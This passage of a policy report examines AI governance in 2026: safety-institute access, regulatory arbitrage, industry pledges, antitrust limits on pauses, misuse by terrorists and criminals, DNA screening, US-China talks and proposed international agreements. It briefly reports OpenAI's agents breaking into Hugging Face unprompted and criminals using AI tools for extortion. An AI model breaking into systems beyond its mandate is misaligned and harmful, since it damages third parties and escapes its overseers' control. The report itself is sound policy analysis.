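The United Kingdom has more expertise in testing than Australia but was just as dependent. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations on 1 September 2026, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that "no organisations outside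 of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Anthropic's reason for doing this is less certain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed officials, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. AISI also lost only some of its access, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in October the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others.

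A British law requiring access would protect AISI if a developer lost interest in cooperating. It would be less useful if Washington told the developer to refuse, because the company would probably obey its own government and delay the British release.

### What would a firm have to move?

Companies can sometimes escape a rule by moving an activity to a country with weaker rules, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage. How easy this is depends on what triggers the rule.

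Rules that apply where training takes place are the easiest to avoid, because a company can rent a data centre in another country without moving its staff. The Australian committee wants companies that train models in Australia to disclose their data, but a developer could avoid this duty by training in Texas and selling the model in Sydney. Copyright law gives developers another reason to train abroad. Frontier developers regard the current law as a barrier to training in Australia, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* says that no company should train on Australian creative works without the artists' control.

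A rule that applies to companies based in a country is harder to escape. To avoid it, a company would have to move its legal headquarters, and perhaps its researchers and chips too if the government looked at where the work was done. The researchers may not want to move. An American developer moving abroad would also need permission to take advanced chips with it, and the US government could treat it as a foreign customer under export controls.

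When a rule applies to sales, as the AI Act largely does, relocation achieves nothing. A developer can escape only by giving up the customers. It does better to stay if

π > c + d

where π is its annual profit in the market, c is the yearly cost of complying and d is any profit it loses elsewhere because it complies. Suppose that a developer earns $5 billion a year, 2% of it in Australia and 20% in the EU. Evaluators and incident reports that cost $10 million a year are worth accepting even for the $100 million it earns in Australia. Now suppose that a government wants a delay to every worldwide release, which would cost the developer 5% of its profits in other countries. For Australia's sake that means losing $245 million to keep $100 million, so the developer would leave. For the EU's sake it means losing $200 million to keep $1 billion, so it would stay. A smaller state acting alone can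 therefore demand information and local precautions, but probably can't dictate the pace of development.

Companies have responded in both ways. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service within a month after adding privacy notices and an age check. In 2024 Meta kept some new Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

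A firm can withhold investment from a country more easily than it can stop selling there. Computer Weekly writes that Anthropic has reportedly warned that its planned investments in Australia depend on clarity over copyright and its legal obligations. The Australian government's July policy aims both to attract such investment and to attach conditions to market access (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *From Principles to Power Points*). A government that has promised voters new data centres may find it hard to insist on strict conditions.

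### Promises between competitors

Developers can also restrain themselves, and several once promised to do so. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain without falling behind.

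By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The promises from Anthropic and OpenAI are useful because evaluators could report problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet. But admitting evaluators would delay a company much less than a slowdown would, so the promises are weak evidence of whether either company would accept a delay that its rivals refused.

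Later that month six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might still pursue a signatory that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it. A signatory that openly withdrew would be at much less risk of such action, as Anthropic was when it changed its own policy.

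### Could they lawfully agree to slow down?

If no developer will slow down alone, several could sign a contract to slow down together. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act makes this risky, because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those that fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effects on competition. A promise by three companies to train nothing larger than their current models for a year would look a lot like a limit on output. Violating the act can bring a company a criminal fine of $100 million or more and its executives up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

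AI companies would argue that the pause made everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers similarly defended their ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would struggle to distinguish their case, because their reason for wanting a pause is that competition makes developers careless.

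European law gives firms a little more room to cooperate. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts an agreement that promotes progress and shares the benefits with consumers, if its restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission applied this exemption to washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing their least efficient machines. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to avoid competition on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An AI agreement that held back only models failing a published safety test would resemble the washing-machine case, while a general halt to research would be closer to the diesel case.

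Short of a joint pause, companies can share findings about dangerous behaviour, develop common tests and lobby together for a law that slows them all down. Each company can also pause on its own. Publicly offering to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, because officials could treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

Governments can remove most of the antitrust risk of a slowdown by ordering it themselves. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. That defence would not bind the European Commission or the competition authorities in Seoul and Tokyo, so a worldwide pause among companies would need their approval too. This gives the EU and middle powers some influence over an agreement between American developers.

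### Do these rules protect large companies?

Many compliance costs are similar for every frontier developer, whatever its size. If safety documents, auditors and lawyers cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.05% for one with sales of $20 billion. Large companies can also afford to help shape the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which critics could take as a sign that the burden would fall harder on the two companies' competitors.

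California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The EU has no revenue floor for its strictest duties, but a company that reaches even its compute threshold has already spent heavily. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so $10 million for compliance is noticeable but not the main obstacle to a newcomer.

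Small companies can also gain from enforcement, especially if they depend on a larger company's model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe for its silence. Its complaint is some evidence that not all small companies see regulation as a favour to their larger rivals.

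The revenue exemption is flawed because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a frontier model and avoid California's heaviest duties. Removing the exemption would burden start-ups less under a reporting rule than under a licensing system. A start-up has fewer records to search for incidents, so reporting would cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. Under a licensing system, it would need permission from officials who would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a new competitor, which would give them a strong reason to refuse.

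## What can be done about groups outside any government's control?

Fines and sales bans work on companies that want to stay in business, but not on terrorist cells or ransomware gangs whose members already risk prison. Governments can try to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, or to make their attacks fail or do less damage. How much effort each approach deserves depends on what AI adds to the groups' existing abilities.

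### Can AI teach a novice to make a virus?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Each worked alone for eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that doesn't cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

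The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters, more than doubling them, or anything in between.

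The range is wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the smaller tasks suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

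The trial could understate the danger, because the models are from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training on them. It could also overstate the danger, because participants were given a working laboratory and ready-made DNA fragments, which a real group would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial did not test people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in these techniques, whom a serious group would try to recruit first.

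### Criminals already use AI to break into computers

Hacking needs no laboratory, and criminals have already used AI for it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used it to help find ways in, choose which data to steal and write ransom notes, some demanding more than $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon's security staff described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 50 countries within about six weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and tended to give up on well-defended networks.

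These cases show that AI lets one person attack many targets quickly. We don't know how much of the damage the same person could have done without it, because nobody has run a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. The reports also cover only criminals a company noticed. Someone running a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

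More capable systems could cause more harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a criminal directing them. A criminal gang with a similar model could use it to attack a hospital.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a private group that tried hard to make weapons of mass destruction. It had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists, including a biologist who had done graduate work in virology. The police largely left it alone for years.

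Its biological programme failed anyway. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no illnesses were confirmed. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists did better, but the plant they built to make tons of the nerve agent sarin never worked properly. They used a small, impure batch and a crude method of release for the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. A purer agent in larger amounts could have killed many more.

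Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 CNAS study of the cult. They stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task with someone who has mastered it. Aum's secrecy made this hard to get, since its scientists couldn't ask outside experts why an experiment had failed. An AI model could have partly made up for this by diagnosing failures in private, but it could not have given them manual skill or stopped their leader from changing his plans.

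Aum is only one case, and skilled individuals have done more with fewer resources. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He already had the skill and the material, which most groups lack.

### A law that binds every state

International law already requires governments to keep some dangerous technologies from non-state actors. In early 2004 investigators exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all members without a signature or ratification. A similar resolution on AI would bind even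 states that would refuse to sign a treaty.

| What Resolution 1540 requires of a state | What an AI counterpart could require |
|---|---|
| Give no support to groups that seek these weapons | Give such groups no models or computing power |
| Outlaw their attempts to make, acquire or use the weapons | Outlaw using AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack or disable vital services |
| Account for related materials and guard them | Set security standards for the weights of dangerous models and keep a register of large clusters |
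| Control borders, exports and financing | License chip exports and make cloud companies identify their customers |

States also report their measures to a committee of the Council, and would presumably do the same for AI.

For biological weapons, the second duty already applies whatever tools a group uses, so it covers a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a chatbot. A new resolution would add more on cyberattacks, which Resolution 1540 leaves out, and on the supply of chips and models. It would have to define a dangerous model, which is harder than listing nuclear materials because the same weights that help an attacker also help students and programmers. It would also have to specify whether a state may let companies publish such weights. The United States and China could each veto the resolution.

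The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that laws would come faster than enforcement. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report, but a report mostly lists the laws a state has passed. In 2016 the Council called for more attention to enforcement, financing, the security of materials and export controls, which make up most of what it had demanded in 2004. The committee has at most nine experts to help it monitor every country, and it cannot impose penalties. Many poorer states have never had the staff to carry out the resolution.

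An AI version would have the advantage of involving fewer countries. Any country can have a laboratory with dangerous microbes, but by the Oxford count only 33 have data centres able to train or run AI, and fewer still have companies with weights worth stealing. A modest programme of money and training for those states would cover most of the hardware, but not the ordinary computers on which a group could run a small downloaded model.

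### Stop the spread, or prepare for it?

The most ambitious plan for keeping dangerous AI from such groups is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. For rival states they rely on the threat of sabotage. For terrorists and criminals they propose nonproliferation, and Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, summarises its three parts:

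- **Compute security:** governments track advanced chips, so that groups cannot gather enough of them.
- **Information security:** developers guard the weights of models that could help with an attack.
- **AI safeguards:** developers build in measures, such as refusals, that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

A group that can't train or steal a model has to use a developer's service, where safeguards apply and the developer can close the group's account. If anyone publishes a model as capable as the developer's, the group can use that instead and avoid these controls.

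Helen Toner, a policy researcher, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that a single one could kill millions. But she objects to the plan because the cost of any fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone who owned land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

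Nuclear controls didn't face that problem. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that these controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

So the disagreement turns on an empirical question, which is how quickly a dangerous capability becomes cheap. Suppose that training a model with such a capability costs $140 million today, and that a group can spend $100,000. The price has to fall 1,400-fold, which takes

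t = ln(1,400) / ln f

years if it falls by a factor of f each year. With the rates of progress described earlier, the wait is:

| What gets cheaper | Annual fall in price | Years until the group can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 22 |
| Chips, with methods improving 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 7 |
| Chips, with methods improving 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 5 |
| Chips, with methods improving 6-fold | 8.5-fold | 3.4 |

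On current estimates, nonproliferation would work for three to seven years, or somewhat longer against a group that lacked the skill to train models. It could work for a generation if methods stopped improving. Even three years is far longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking, so what nonproliferation can achieve depends mostly on whether companies publish the weights of such models, and less on tracking chips.

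Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a capability spreads, much like the "critical period" of Pilz and colleagues, and would use that time to prepare. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, build systems that detect outbreaks early, and help power companies and water utilities improve their security. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, but opposes a system of restrictions meant to last indefinitely, because it would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She also says many people who argue for nonproliferation only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which isn't far from her own view.

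In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help an attacker, because a request often looks innocent on its own. A request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and scan the links. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies makes society fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everybody at once.

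*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes preparation as a cycle in which a society identifies the risks that new systems bring, works out possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. It defines a resilient society as one with a strong capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Measuring is difficult because nobody can observe how a country would cope with an attack that hasn't happened. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests defining the outcome that matters and the capacities thought to produce it, then designing a way to measure them. Without such a measure, a government that invests in resilience may never find out whether the money helped.

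Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advances very fast or if utilities cannot change their practices in time. Resilience also falls short where some defences, such as new vaccines, take longer to develop than the buffer lasts. A delay is therefore more valuable for biology than for hacking, where repairs are quicker. A government could reasonably allow the publication of a model good at finding software flaws while forbidding the publication of one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

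### Screening orders for DNA

Some controls work even after a model has spread, because they apply to other things that an attacker needs. Toner lists DNA synthesis screening among them. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that manufacture it and send it by post. A company that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. Its software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
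2. If there is a match, a specialist examines the order, since many matches are harmless.
3. Staff check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. The company fills the order, or refuses it and may alert the authorities.

Screening acts at a stage that the trial by Hong and colleagues left out, because their participants received their DNA fragments from the organisers.

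Screening DNA orders costs a modest amount. If a company gets a million orders a year and its software flags 1% of them, specialists have 10,000 to examine. At an hour each, that is full-time work for about six people. But customers gain nothing from the checks, and a company that skips them can deliver sooner and charge less. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, screen voluntarily and are often said to hold about 80% of the market, but an attacker needs only one supplier from the remainder.

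Legislation could close that gap, but American rules have covered only part of the market. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

AI can weaken the screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences differed from those in the databases, and screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing, and after an update it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work as toxins. They tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. This is a small example of an adaptation buffer,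 because the defenders had a fix before most attackers knew of the problem.

Screening has other limits. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site, so the manufacturers would have to build in similar checks and verify who is buying the machines. Screening also does not stop a group from taking a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory's freezer. Aum worked with microbes long before mail-order DNA was common.

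The equivalent controls against hackers are often basic security measures. The attacker Amazon described got through firewalls protected only by a password. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would have stopped much of that campaign, whatever AI the attacker had.

### What if no control is enough?

DNA screening helps because a pathogen still takes special materials. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a weapon took nothing special at all. He imagines a history in which physicists discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. His argument runs as follows:

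1. Research keeps producing new capabilities, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will be dangerous.
2. One of them may eventually let a few people destroy a city, or worse.
3. Among billions of people, some would want to do it.
4. States today cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop nearly all of them, and no world authority can make every state try.
5. So if such a capability appears, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger.

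To show what stronger policing might mean, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. At $140 per person per year, watching eight billion people would cost $1.1 trillion, about 1% of the world's income. He argues that the world might one day have to choose between something like this system and destruction, but he does not recommend building it now and recognises that it could make a tyranny permanent.

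Even this system might not work. Suppose that 800 people worldwide, or one in ten million, are trying to build such a weapon, and that the software flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Officers would have to investigate eight million innocent people to find 792 guilty ones, and would still miss eight. If each of those eight could destroy a city, the surveillance would reduce the disaster but not prevent it.

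The second step of the argument is the most doubtful. Aum's failures and the low success rates in the wet-lab trial suggest that the deadliest known weapons still take rare skill. AI could change that, but so far the evidence for monitoring particular purchases, such as DNA and large numbers of chips, is much stronger than the evidence for monitoring people. Toner complains that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risks, and says that those who don't mean that should avoid implying it. Before putting cameras in every home, a government that accepted Bostrom's argument would at least have to show that less drastic measures had failed.

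### What the United States and China have agreed

American companies make most of the strongest closed models, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open ones, so the American and Chinese governments could do more than any others to slow the spread of powerful models. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York.

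The next day Bessent said he wanted to discuss protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". He named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as possible examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* describes the protocols as a next step that would deal with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

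The governments' announcements after the September summit were narrower. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention non-state actors. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel may or may not cover an attack by a criminal gang using a downloaded Chinese model.

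Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump came home announcing "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

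In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The reported agreement concerns armies and would not restrain a private group. The two sides scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

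By late November, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had announced no shared rule on keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. Wider plans also face resistance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". This disagreement makes a new version of Resolution 1540 unlikely for now.

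Non-state actors are still a promising subject for cooperation, because neither government gains if terrorists acquire a pathogen. The Chinese research centre Tsinghua CISS calls their misuse of AI the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrower work, such as exchanges on safety tests and joint rehearsals for an AI emergency. Cooperation may be harder on cybercrime than on biology, since governments sometimes tolerate or use hackers who attack their rivals. The two sides might also disagree about which groups are outside a government's control.

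MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour modest technical exchanges on subjects including cyber threats and weapons-related misuse. They would keep export controls and open-source policy off the table. That may well make the talks easier, but published weights are the main way a small group could obtain a very capable model. A useful first step might be for each side to promise to test open models for biological and hacking skills before release, and to warn the other some months ahead if the results are alarming. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, so they would bear most of the delay, and Beijing would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

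## What global agreements have been proposed?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed on little more than further talks, but researchers had already worked out what a full agreement on AI might contain. Four of their designs cover most of the options. Under one, countries that refuse to regulate AI would lose customers, and under two others they would lose access to chips. The fourth would stop everyone from training more advanced models. Much of the thinking behind these designs comes from nuclear weapons policy.

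### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Part of the credit probably goes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which has four main terms:

- The five states that had tested a bomb by the start of 1967 promise not to pass nuclear weapons on, and all other members promise not to acquire them.
- Members without weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Exporters may send them nuclear material only under the agency's safeguards.
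- Members share civilian nuclear technology.
- All members negotiate towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons by the end of 1966. Countries without these weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them, and they held out for promises of nuclear technology and disarmament. Some had bargaining power because they could have built a bomb within a decade, but the countries that couldn't got the same terms.

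The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, concedes such failures in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, but still calls the regime "one of the last points of stability that we have".

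In one respect, AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

The analogy fails in other respects. A power reactor usually runs on uranium enriched to about 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, so an inspector can tell them apart by measuring. But the same data centre can train a cancer-diagnosis model one month and a hacking model the next. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them, which is impossible with uranium. Toner's objection to nonproliferation applies too, because a given AI capability needs less compute every year.

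The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, which suited the five that had them. An AI agreement that similarly exempted the United States and China from inspections would miss most of the danger, because the most advanced AI training takes place there.

### Certify countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes aviation as its main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground planes itself, but if a country falls short of its standards, the American aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the United States therefore has a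 good reason to hire competent safety inspectors.

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would work in much the same way:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. It might license large AI developers, any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
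3. The IAIO checks both the law and the government's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country or declines to.
4. Certified countries refuse to import AI from uncertified ones, or goods made with it. They can also refuse to sell them chips.
5. In the strictest version, a country that does not write these refusals into its law cannot be certified itself.

The last step is meant to give governments a reason to punish countries that break the rules. Under international agreements, each government would often rather leave this to others because it is costly. If certification depends on applying the trade restrictions, a government that does nothing risks losing its own access to other markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this could also make the arrangement fragile, because if one important market left, others might drop the requirement.

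A small country would give up attracting developers with lax rules in return for being able to trade freely in AI. It wouldn't need its own testing institute, because the International AI Organization (IAIO) would monitor its companies on request. Its own courts and officials would still have to punish violations.

A company in a larger country would deal only with its national regulator. This would protect its trade secrets, since foreign inspectors would not see how its models work. Leaks are a concern because some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A country could also recommend a safety standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reasons, although other members would have less reason to adopt a standard they didn't understand.

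The IAIO could start with a few countries and no treaty, but it would have no force unless countries with large markets joined. Its hardest decision would be whether to certify the great powers. If it found American regulation inadequate, Japan and Germany would have to ban American AI and any goods made with it, so they would be under great pressure to find the regulation adequate. The United States might also demand a permanent seat on the board, as the IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A permanent seat would help persuade the United States to join, but it would make the IAIO even less likely to rule against it.

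The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by putting its riskiest project under the defence ministry. Import bans are also hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from a car part which model helped to design it.

### Inspectors, and chips for those who admit them

Belfield's plan is closer to the nuclear model and has two main institutions. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would set safety standards, check that companies and data centres followed them, and help members benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The agency would examine individual projects, while the IAIO would mainly examine governments, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

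The agency would grow out of the national institutes that already test models. The institutes would compare methods, turn the best ones into common standards at international summits, monitor data centres remotely and eventually let inspectors in. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree its standard terms for inspections. This pace is slow given that open models trail closed ones by only months.

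At the start, only the countries that dominate the chip supply chain would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Any other country could join by regulating its developers to the agency's standards and keeping track of its chips. It could then import as many chips as it could afford. If a company refused to cooperate, its own government might stop it from accumulating chips.

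The plan targets "compute havens", countries that would use weak rules to attract developers, much as tax havens attract money. It would deny them large quantities of new chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling wouldn't help them for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. This is true for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but less true for one that wants a particular dangerous capability, since old chips become more useful for that purpose as training methods improve.

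Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Current export controls either deny China the best chips or require licences for them, so the agreement would at least offer Beijing a way to obtain them. But Beijing might not accept inspectors from an agency run by its rivals, and an agency without China would have no authority over the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Smuggling would also help outsiders more than Belfield supposed. In 2024 he described it as relatively small, but a later estimate by Epoch AI contradicts this.

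Critics have said that governments don't agree on the dangers of AI, that nobody can inspect software the way they inspect uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence, that training takes enormous and visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His point about data centres is a good one for training, but inspecting them doesn't help once somebody has published or stolen a model. He also says that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters.

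### Benefits in return for restraint

Countries may want more from an agreement than permission to buy chips. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered the world the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar offer for AI. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from acquiring dangerous systems.

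The countries that gained most from AI would have to help the others. They could provide cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or money. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to shape these terms from the beginning, because many feel that the nuclear promises fell short and because China may offer aid with fewer conditions.

Belfield reports that a French government commission has recommended a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. If the mechanism were a 1% levy on the $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend in 2026, it would raise $7 billion. Split among a hundred countries, that would be $70 million each, enough for about 250 chips at the price South Korea has budgeted. This amount could pay for useful services, but it wouldn't compensate a country for giving up a national AI industry.

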